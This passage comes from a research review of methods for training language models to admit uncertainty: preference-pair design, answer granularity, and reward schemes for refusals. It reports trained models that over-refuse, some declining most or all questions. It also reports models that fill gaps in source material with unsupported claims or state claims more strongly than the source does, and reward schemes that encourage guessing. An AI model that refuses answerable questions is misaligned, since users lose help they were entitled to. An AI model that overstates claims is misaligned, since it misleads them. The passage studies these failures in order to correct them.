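The model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers than before on Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, although the paper describes the losses in recall as minor. Much of the improvement in precision came from the model declining questions, which both stages of the method train it to do.

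The model's answers became more informative. On the training benchmark whose answers come at several levels of detail, its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2, compared with 58.0 after plain SFT on the most detailed answers. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, the model listed 17.4% of those answers, up from 8.9%, without any loss of precision.

Both stages contributed to the gain in precision. On TriviaQA, precision was 59.5% without the first stage and 57.1% without the second, compared with 70.1% for the full method.

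The preference for detail may also have taught the model to write longer answers. Of 200 errors that Cohen and colleagues examined, 84% were on questions the original model had also got wrong. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to treat length as a sign of detail.

The paper also acknowledges that its procedure treats a partly correct answer as wrong. For example, if the model names the right designer of a bridge but gives the wrong year, the first stage may train it to say "I don't know", even though the best target would keep the designer's name.

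### Matching the level of detail to the model's knowledge

InFact takes its more detailed targets from an answer key, so it may teach a model to say "Honolulu" when the model knows only "United States". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, take their targets from the model being trained. Their main data covers the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people, and the targets come from repeated sampling:

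1. The model answers each question 20 times.
2. A program converts each answer to a value and works out the coarser values it implies. March 14, 1879 implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. Every city implies a region, a country and a continent.
3. The target is the most detailed value that at least 16 of the 20 answers share. If at least 16 answers are usable but share no value, the target is "I don't know".
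4. The program rewrites the model's sampled sentences to state that value, and the model trains on them with SFT.

Suppose 9 of 20 answers say that a bridge opened in 1907, 5 say 1904, 4 say 1909 and 2 say 1912. No year has 16 votes, but 18 answers fall in the same decade, so the target is "the 1900s". This resembles a knowledge threshold applied separately to each level of detail, but it measures agreement instead of correctness, so if all 20 answers give the same false year, that year is the target.

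The method produces very different data for different models. The smallest, LFM2.5-1.2B, received 89 targets with an exact day and 748 "I don't know" targets. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, received 1,318 with an exact day and 105 "I don't know" targets. Ellinger and Groh also added a few dozen targets on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these, they picked the most detailed correct answer that the model rated as more likely than 20 wrong alternatives.

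Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such training because vague answers are easy to get right. Ellinger and Groh therefore score an answer by how much it narrows the possibilities. Let $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ be the range of possibilities before the answer, $\Omega(\ell)$ the range left by an answer at level $\ell$, and $\Omega^{\star}$ the range left by the most detailed level. The information gain of a correct answer is

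$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log\big(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega(\ell)\big)}{\log\big(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega^{\star}\big)}.$$

An answer's utility is $G(\ell)$ if it is correct, 0 if the model gives no answer, and −1 if it is wrong. $G(\ell)$ is higher for more specific answers. For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years, and a correct day scores 1, a month 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. For places, the starting range is the 1,092 cities in the data, so a correct city scores 1, a region 0.80, a country 0.51 and a continent 0.18.

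These values determine when an answer is worth the risk. Naming a day is better than saying nothing if the day is more than 50% likely to be right. Naming a century is better than saying nothing only if the century is at least 85% likely to be right, because a correct century is worth so little. When the year is certain to be right, naming a day instead is better only if the day is at least 77% likely to be right.

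Ellinger and Groh compared the trained models with a simple alternative that cuts all of the original model's answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year. They picked the level that scored best on the test itself, which makes the alternative harder to beat. The utilities below are multiplied by 100. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores with and without the penalty for errors.

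| Model | Questions | Utility before | Best fixed level | Utility after | Wrong before | Wrong after | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 86% | 14% | 30% |
| | Places | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 | 65% | 8% | 44% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | 61% | 10% | 20% |
| | Places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | 39% | 19% | 10% |
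| | Places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 | 59% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 48% | 36% | 2% |
| | Places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 40% | 39% | 0% |

The three smaller models beat both their original versions and the best fixed level. Their lead over the fixed level is clearly larger than chance would explain in three of the six cases: LFM and Qwen on places, and Ministral on dates. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because reducing all of LFM's dates to a century made 87% of them correct but gave a utility of only 3.4.

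Part of the gain came from refusing rather than from giving coarser answers. After training, Ministral declined 62% of the questions about places and answered 32% correctly, down from 44%, even though coarser answers counted as correct. If errors had carried no penalty, utility on these questions would have fallen for all four models.

Training improved Gemma on dates, but cutting its original answers to the year would have helped more. Its utility on places hardly changed. It almost never declined to answer and still got more than a third of the questions wrong, probably because its samples often contained the same error. For example, the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 samples gave 1898, as did the trained model. Prompting Gemma for the level of detail it was confident about worked better on places than training did, with a utility of 33.0.

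Ellinger and Groh also tested kinds of question they had left out of training, such as who wrote a book or who owns a company. The share of correct answers rose in all four models. They then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, ranking a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. If both answers were correct, the more detailed one won. The trained version won more often than the original for the three smaller models, but for Gemma the original won about 47% of the comparisons and the trained version 14%.

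The original Gemma declined about half of these questions, while the trained version declined 3%. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original won, it declined and the trained version gave a wrong answer. Only about 2% of Gemma's training targets were refusals, which may have taught it to stop declining. Because the same ranking puts avoiding errors first, it can also favour answers that contain almost no information. Stock replies such as "The book was written by an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not.

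On each of three sets of new questions, all four trained models were more likely to make an answer less specific if the original model had been unsure of it. Low confidence multiplied the odds of a less specific answer by 11 for Qwen on one set, but by only 1.3 for LFM on another.

Tests on LFM compared training methods on the same kind of data. Contrastive training teaches a model by comparing options, as preference pairs do, instead of giving it an answer to imitate.

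| Training | Dates: accuracy | Dates: utility | Places: accuracy | Places: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 28.1% | −47.0 | 31.5% | −27.2 |
| SFT and contrastive | 50.8% | 6.3 | 33.1% | −3.4 |
| SFT, "I don't know" at full weight | 53.0% | 6.3 | 37.7% | −1.3 |
| SFT, "I don't know" at half weight | 64.0% | 8.3 | 48.9% | −0.1 |
| SFT without "I don't know" | 79.2% | 1.4 | 68.9% | −4.9 |

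SFT alone had the highest utility for both dates and places, although Ellinger and Groh had expected the combination to work best. This is some evidence against using pairs to teach granularity, but it comes from one very small model and doesn't include DPO.

Dropping the "I don't know" targets raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points but lowered utility. Without them, the model answers questions even when its sampled answers have nothing in common. Many of the extra correct answers are too coarse to add much utility, while each extra error loses a full point.

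Another test checked whether the gain came merely from training the model on its own rewritten sentences. LFM did slightly worse than before training when the targets were single answers at their original level of detail. When the targets were the shared values, utility rose from −73.5 to 3.5 on dates and from −34.1 to 2.1 on places. The targets were therefore useful because the samples agreed on them.

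### Questions that the evidence covers only in part

When a question has several parts, the right response may be to answer one and decline another. A label for the whole response can't capture this. The legal dataset described earlier, for example, labeled each response as either an attempted answer or a refusal.

Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a small pilot test that scored each part of an answer separately. Each of the 30 cases has a three-part question and reference material that covers one, two or all three parts. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times, first with the material alone and then with an added instruction to use only the material and say which parts it didn't cover.

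| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5: material alone | With instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: material alone | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |

Both models could mostly recognise gaps in the material but filled them unless told not to. Llama also withheld a few answers that the material supported. The experiment used prompts and no training, so it shows what a builder may need to correct but does not test whether preference pairs would correct it.

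Most of the errors that remained under the instruction were answers that made a claim stronger than it was in the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the required score is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". These errors are hard to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses for the figures in the table. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku's answers and from 8% to 19% for Llama's. Mohammadi checked 30 parts by hand and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22.

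A builder could turn each of these failures into a rejected answer. Suppose the material says that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 and doesn't mention averages. The chosen answer would be "Most programmes require 6.5. The material doesn't say whether your average is enough."

| Rejected answer | What the pair discourages |
|---|---|
| "Most programmes require 6.5. Your average is enough." | Filling a gap |
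| "The material doesn't answer your questions." | Declining a part that the material covers |
| "You need 6.5. The material doesn't say whether your average is enough." | Strengthening the material |

The judges' disagreement is a problem for the last kind of pair if a model has to find the strengthened answers among sampled responses, because it may label some of them as chosen. The builder could avoid relying on a judge by deleting a qualifier such as "most" from a faithful answer and labeling the edited version as rejected. *When2Call* similarly made rejected responses by damaging correct tool calls.

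## Unintended differences between chosen and rejected answers

Deleting "most" from a faithful answer produces a pair of answers that differ by one word, so a model can learn little else from them. In most honesty data, the two answers differ in several ways. The chosen answer may be a short refusal that the builder wrote, and the rejected one a long paragraph that the model wrote. The DPO loss doesn't separate the intended difference from the others, and a model can detect length or a stock phrase more easily than whether it knows a date.

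### How surface features enter training

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when DPO teaches a feature that has nothing to do with quality. They analysed a simple model in which an answer's log probability is a weighted sum of features, such as its length. If $f(y)$ is the value of one feature, the first training step changes the weight on it in proportion to

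$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y_w) - f(y_l)\big],$$

the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. Any feature with a nonzero average difference starts to gain or lose weight at once. More pairs from the same source don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same average. A feature can also gain weight when its average difference is zero, if it varies from pair to pair along with a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks and large language models.

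Even a small difference can have a large effect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and rejected answers, that model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

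Suppose "As far as I know" opens 6% of chosen answers and 4% of rejected ones, and the two sets are otherwise alike. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that used the phrase in 5% of its answers before training would use it in 79% of them if training fully minimized the loss. Training usually stops well before that point, but a builder who reads through the data would probably not notice the imbalance.

### A flawed pair and its correction

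Suppose the model doesn't know when a bridge opened, and the builder wants it to admit this. A careless pair might be:

- **Chosen:** "I am not sure what the answer is."
- **Rejected:** "The bridge opened in 1912 after three years of construction. It was the first in the county with a steel frame, and it still carries road traffic today."

The intended lesson is not to invent a date, but the pair contains several others:

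| Difference | What the model may learn instead |
|---|---|
| 8 words against 28 | Write less |
| A fixed sentence against free text | Produce that sentence |
| A flat tone against an informative one | Sound less engaged |
| The builder's text against the model's own | Move away from its usual way of writing |
| No claims against several | Avoid true claims too, such as the one about traffic |

Adding pairs in which an answer is chosen over the refusal stops the refusal from always winning, but it may not remove the preference for shorter text. If the builder takes those answers from an answer key, a typical pair has "Ada Holt" (2 words) as the chosen answer and the same 8-word refusal as the rejected one, so the shorter text wins in both kinds of pair.

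A better version starts from one sampled answer and changes only the part that the model doesn't know:

- **Chosen:** "I don't know when the bridge opened, but it still carries road traffic today."
- **Rejected:** "The bridge opened in 1912 and still carries road traffic today."

In the matching pair for a known fact, the chosen answer is "Ada Holt designed the bridge, and it still carries road traffic today" and the rejected answer is "I don't know who designed the bridge, but it still carries road traffic today."

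| Version | Refusal chosen | Answer chosen | Average length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 words against 28 | 2 words against 8 | −13 words |
| Corrected | 14 words against 11 | 12 words against 14 | +0.5 words |

In the corrected set, "I don't know" appears once as chosen and once as rejected, and the remark about traffic appears in every answer. Across many such pairs, the main predictor of the label is whether the model has learned the fact. The builder should still vary the wording, since a model trained on one refusal sentence may learn only to reproduce it.

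Where surface differences remain, Moya and colleagues suggest adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only on the surface. Someone building preference data for honesty could pair "I don't know when it opened" with a longer, more apologetic refusal and randomly label one as chosen. A model that favours either style then does better on half the ties and worse on the other half, but loses more than it gains. In their language-model experiments, ties reduced reliance on surface features without lowering accuracy on the original kind of data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to pick the most useful ties from a fixed pool when the training budget is limited.

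Tone needs the same attention as length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists an agreeable tone, along with verbosity and sycophancy, among the features that reward models exploit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links such biases to the training data and reduces them by adding counterfactual examples that target a specific bias.

### When the correction lengthens the answers

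In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) show how hard it can be to remove style from the training signal afterwards. They aimed to improve recall, not honesty. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, mostly long stories, then built 52,582 preference pairs from questions about the articles. The chosen answer was a reference answer in a fixed format, and the rejected one was the model's own response.

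The rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of the pairs. In multiple-choice pairs, rejected answers averaged 135 words and chosen answers 61. The rejected answer was also factually correct about two thirds of the time, so in most pairs DPO lowered the probability of a correct answer because of its style. The measured share of correct answers depends heavily on the judge's information and instructions. GPT-5 mini marked about 11% of the rejected multiple-choice answers as wrong when given only the question and the two answers, and about 33% when also given the article and stricter instructions.

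Style-debiased DPO reverses the preference in pairs whose rejected answer is correct, and weights the reversed pairs so that the two groups have equal and opposite effects on style. For example, if one pair in three has a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets half the weight of an ordinary one, so two reversed pairs offset one ordinary pair's push towards the reference style. In principle, this leaves only the factual difference between the answers.

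The accuracy figures below come from multiple-choice questions that the model answered from memory. SamPO is an existing method that compares the same number of tokens (text fragments) from each answer to remove the influence of length.

| Training | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 words | 56.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 15 words | 54.6% |
| SamPO | 2 words | 57.3% |
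| Style-debiased DPO, best point | 200 words | 59.2% |
| Style-debiased DPO, end of training | 382 words | 58.0% |

Ordinary DPO roughly halved answer length, and the correction made answers many times longer. Some of the extra length was useful, because the model often recalled the relevant part of the story before picking an option. But by the end of training, 14% of the responses reached the length limit. Those Yamamoto and Kawahara inspected gave an answer early and then repeated a sentence, in one case 23 times. The balance between the groups applies only to their average pull at the very start of training, and nothing maintains it as the model changes.

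The outcome also depends on the training settings. At twice the learning rate, responses from the model trained with ordinary DPO averaged 223 words at the end of training, and only 64% of them gave an answer in a usable format. The accuracy gain is less certain than the change in length, since the best accuracies of three training runs ranged from 56.6% to 59.9%.

A second benchmark, on facts that change over time, gives clearer evidence that rejecting correct answers does harm. For Qwen3-8B, 87% of the rejected answers were correct, and ordinary DPO cut accuracy from 84% to 49%. For Gemma4-E2B, 27% were correct, and accuracy fell by one percentage point.

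None of these experiments involved refusals, so their implications for refusals are inferred. If short refusals are chosen over long answers in most pairs, the model may shorten all its answers, including those to questions it can answer correctly. It may also drop the reasoning that helps it recall a fact, and so get more questions wrong. Reversing pairs doesn't readily solve this, because it requires pairs with the same factual content, which a refusal and a correct answer don't have. SamPO's two-word answers also show that removing length from the loss doesn't preserve the length of the output. It seems safer to match lengths when building the pairs and to measure the trained model's answers to questions it could answer before training.

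### How good the chosen and rejected answers should be

Two 2025 studies varied the quality of the answers in DPO data, but both tested general quality, not honesty. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had only undergone SFT. For each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, they ranked five answers by their Skywork reward model scores. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

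| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9. In another test, they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the quality gap between the two answers, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. They conclude that the chosen answers matter much more than the rejected ones.

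On TruthfulQA, the test closest to honesty, the difference is smaller. Improving the chosen answers added 6.1 points, and changing the rejected answers still shifted the score by up to 3.6. The quality scores also make the results harder to apply to honesty. Fein and colleagues found that other Skywork models penalise hedges, so the "best" answers may be unusually confident.

Rejected answers may also matter more in honesty data than in general preference data. A good general answer is usually good in itself, so a model can learn a lot by imitating it. But "I don't know" is appropriate only for some questions, and the training data shows its misuse only when it appears as a rejected answer. The earlier ablations are consistent with this. In *Divide-Then-Align*, removing the model's own wrong answers from the rejected side sharply reduced correct refusals.

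Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, asked how bad the rejected answer should be. They sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven points on the score scale: the minimum, maximum, mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They built a dataset from each of the 21 pairs of points and trained four models on each dataset.

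Training usually worked best when the rejected answers were about two standard deviations below the mean, not at the minimum. With chosen answers two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than with the usual pairing of the best answer with the worst. Too small a gap was much more harmful, with a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean.

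This doesn't contradict the result of Pan and colleagues, whose best setting used the worst answers. Their worst answer was the lowest of five, whereas the minimum in the other study was the lowest of 200. Xiao and colleagues themselves recommend taking the lowest of five random samples as a cheap substitute. (For normally distributed scores, that answer lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position seems less important than avoiding the extremes.)

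The reason to avoid extremes probably applies to honesty too. The worst of 200 samples may be garbled or off topic, and a model can learn to avoid such text without learning anything about its own knowledge. An answer that gives a plausible but wrong year is more useful as the rejected answer.

### Which model wrote the answer

If a stronger model writes every chosen answer and the model in training writes every rejected one, authorship predicts the label perfectly. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO with fixed chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected ones is close to SFT on the chosen answers. Their experiments on UltraFeedback support this, with the two methods scoring 58.0 and 57.1 on TruthfulQA, and 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2. For honesty, this suggests a risk that the model will copy the stronger model's confident detail without having its knowledge.

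On-policy data can raise some benchmark scores and lower others. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With poorer chosen answers, AlpacaEval 2 rose by only about 2 points and TruthfulQA barely changed. These tests don't measure how well a model can identify questions it can't answer, so the results aren't evidence for or against using a model's own mistakes in honesty data.

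Developers of preference data can use another model to edit answers and still include its text among both the chosen and rejected answers. In LoGU, GPT-4o's rewritten text was chosen over the trained model's original answer in one pair and rejected in another, so GPT-4o's style gained no overall advantage.

### Does preference training make a model overconfident?

Training on preference pairs may change a model's confidence even when the pairs don't mention confidence. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One version learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and another from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts on a proposed answer. Each model then solved test problems and checked its own answers, flagging those it judged wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published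 percentages.

| Training | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 51% |
| Pairs of solutions | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 40% |
| Pairs of verdicts | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) | 68% |

Both trained models flagged far fewer of their errors, which Nikazad and Ramanujan interpret as a rise in confidence. But they also flagged fewer right answers. The model trained on verdicts flagged answers less often but more reliably, so it had become more reluctant to flag without clearly getting worse at telling right from wrong. The model trained on solutions flagged answers less often and less reliably. That looks more like overconfidence, although this model also solved more problems, and its remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Each figure is based on only 41 to 59 errors,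 so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers the general explanation that SFT fits the probabilities of answers, while DPO fits preferences between them. Suppose a model checks a group of answers that all look equally reliable to it, and 60% of them are right. SFT on the correct verdicts teaches it to say "yes, this is correct" with a probability of 60%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the earlier formula for the odds of refusing implies that DPO on pairs of "yes" and "no" would instead push the probability of "yes" from 50% towards 98%. If only 40% of the answers were right, DPO would push it towards 2%, so the model's confidence would jump as accuracy passed 50%.

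Xie and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-4B, using the same training data for each. The figures are averages over seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence from the probabilities of the options, and for the other tasks, from the probability of "yes" in a self-check.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
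| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly better than DPO on both measures of confidence. DPO did reduce calibration error from its starting level, but its discrimination declined. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA the error fell from 0.255 to 0.172 while accuracy slipped from 54.2% to 53.3%. They also observed that DPO moved the jump in confidence on TriviaQA to an accuracy of about 50%, as the formula predicts. A jump in the right place can reduce the average error even if confidence stays near 0% or 100%. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO would do to a well-calibrated one.

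Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, report another case in which ordinary DPO improved on the SFT model it started from, lowering the calibration error from 0.112 to 0.101 and the Brier score from 0.211 to 0.198. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the confidence values came from a separate verifier and a judge, not from what the model itself expressed.

Pairs that compare confidence directly provide a stronger counterexample. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed the claims in a long answer, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A fact-checking program checked the claims, and a larger Llama model then corrected the confidence values and the reasoning behind them, leaving the claims unchanged. The corrected version was the chosen answer and the original was the rejected answer.

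On FactBench, a set of questions that call for long answers, DPO on these pairs raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but the calibration error hardly changed (0.157 to 0.159) and the Brier score got slightly worse. Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration gave an AUROC of 0.602. On biographies, DPO raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.688 and lowered the calibration error from 0.438 to 0.195. DPO can therefore teach a model to separate its right claims from its wrong ones when the pairs are about confidence, as LACIE also found, but the model's stated confidence may still not match its accuracy.

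Even in these pairs, the larger model wrote the revised reasoning in every chosen answer, so authorship still predicted the label. Accuracy on biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7%, although both answers in each pair were meant to contain the same claims. The training evidently changed what the model claimed as well as how confident it was.

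## Pairs compared with graded rewards

If a developer ranks a right answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, the preference pairs are the same whether an error would waste a minute of the user's time or lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. The numerical rewards used in reinforcement learning can reflect that difference. The scores for the uncertainty marker, described earlier, did this for hedges, and several projects from 2025 and 2026 do it for refusals and for confidence stated as a number.

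### How the penalty sets a threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. That beats the refusal's 0 when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Take a model that gives the right year for a bridge in six samples out of ten:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for answering at 60% |
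|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The model should answer if the penalty is 1 and decline if it is 3 or 9.

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the top row. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring rewards guessing. A refusal always scores 0 and a guess has some chance of scoring 1, so a model tuned to do well on such tests never gains by declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

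Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions should state a confidence target and a corresponding penalty for errors. For a target of $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They want established tests such as SWE-bench, which marks software patches as right or wrong, to include these targets, because separate hallucination tests do not remove the incentive to guess on the main ones.

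Training with one fixed penalty gives the model one fixed threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty, and describes an alternative that gives finer control over the confidence target.

### Two reward values or three

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a reward that distinguishes refusals from other answers with one that doesn't. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

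The two-value reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-value reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the result for a refusal in three invented groups of eight answers, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Group of eight | Refusal's advantage, two values | Refusal's advantage, three values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 refusals | 0 | +0.75 |
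| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 refusals | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 refusals | −1.00 | −0.25 |

If the reward has only two values, a refusal has the same advantage as an error in every group, so training never favours refusing over guessing wrongly. A three-valued reward reinforces refusals whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which again puts the threshold at 50%.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. These are the results on CRAG, with and without the pages. The refusal rates are 100% minus the published rates of right and wrong answers.

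| Training | With pages: right | Wrong | Declined | From memory: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Two-value reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-value reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With the pages, adding the third reward value reduced right answers by 3.7 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 20.1. If each extra refusal replaced an answer, about one in six of those answers would have been right. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-value model declined to answer 84.5%, while the two-value model got nearly all of them wrong.

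The refusals also stayed selective on school mathematics, which was not in the training data. The three-value model declined 2.7% of the GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%. An SFT model trained to say "I don't know" when none of 256 sampled answers was correct declined 91.3%.

The reward for refusing moves the threshold too. If a refusal earns $a$ points, answering pays when $p$ is above $(a+c)/(1+c)$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ with a penalty of 1, again on CRAG with the pages:

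| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for refusing strikes the best balance. But their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts a refusal as 0, which favors the matching reward. If each refusal counted for half a point, the model in the bottom row would score 51.6 and the one in the middle row 49.2. The right setting depends on what a refusal is worth to the people using the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the reward for refusing directly controls the trade-off, and that moderate values reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger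 models.

All of this assumes reliable marking during training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model marking the answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. The check probably rejected many right answers, which raised the threshold for answering. If a check accepts only 60% of right answers, an answer needs an 83% chance of being right to earn more on average than a refusal. If it accepts fewer than half, even an answer that is certain to be right earns less on average than a refusal.

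### The early drift toward refusal

A fixed three-value reward can also fail early in training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, without giving the model documents or letting it reason before answering. The share of refusals rose quickly while the share of right answers fell. With the smallest batch size they tried, 64, the model soon refused every question. Every answer in a group then earns the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

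Gao and colleagues trace the drift to groups that contain only errors and refusals, like the top row of the invented example. At the start, these are the most common of the groups that affect how often the model refuses, and they always reinforce refusal. The reward is meant to make the model decline questions it can't answer, but a model that starts refusing early also stops trying questions it could have learned to answer. Llama could have learned to answer many more, since its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3% when training rewarded only right answers.

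Wei and colleagues trained a model with the same reward and it didn't collapse, so the collapse isn't inevitable. Their model reasoned before answering and learned from different questions.

KARL's reward depends on the group of eight answers sampled for each question. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1, and refusals and errors both earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this reward. The other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages the model to keep attempting answers. In the second stage, every question uses the group-based reward.

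| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixed three-value reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

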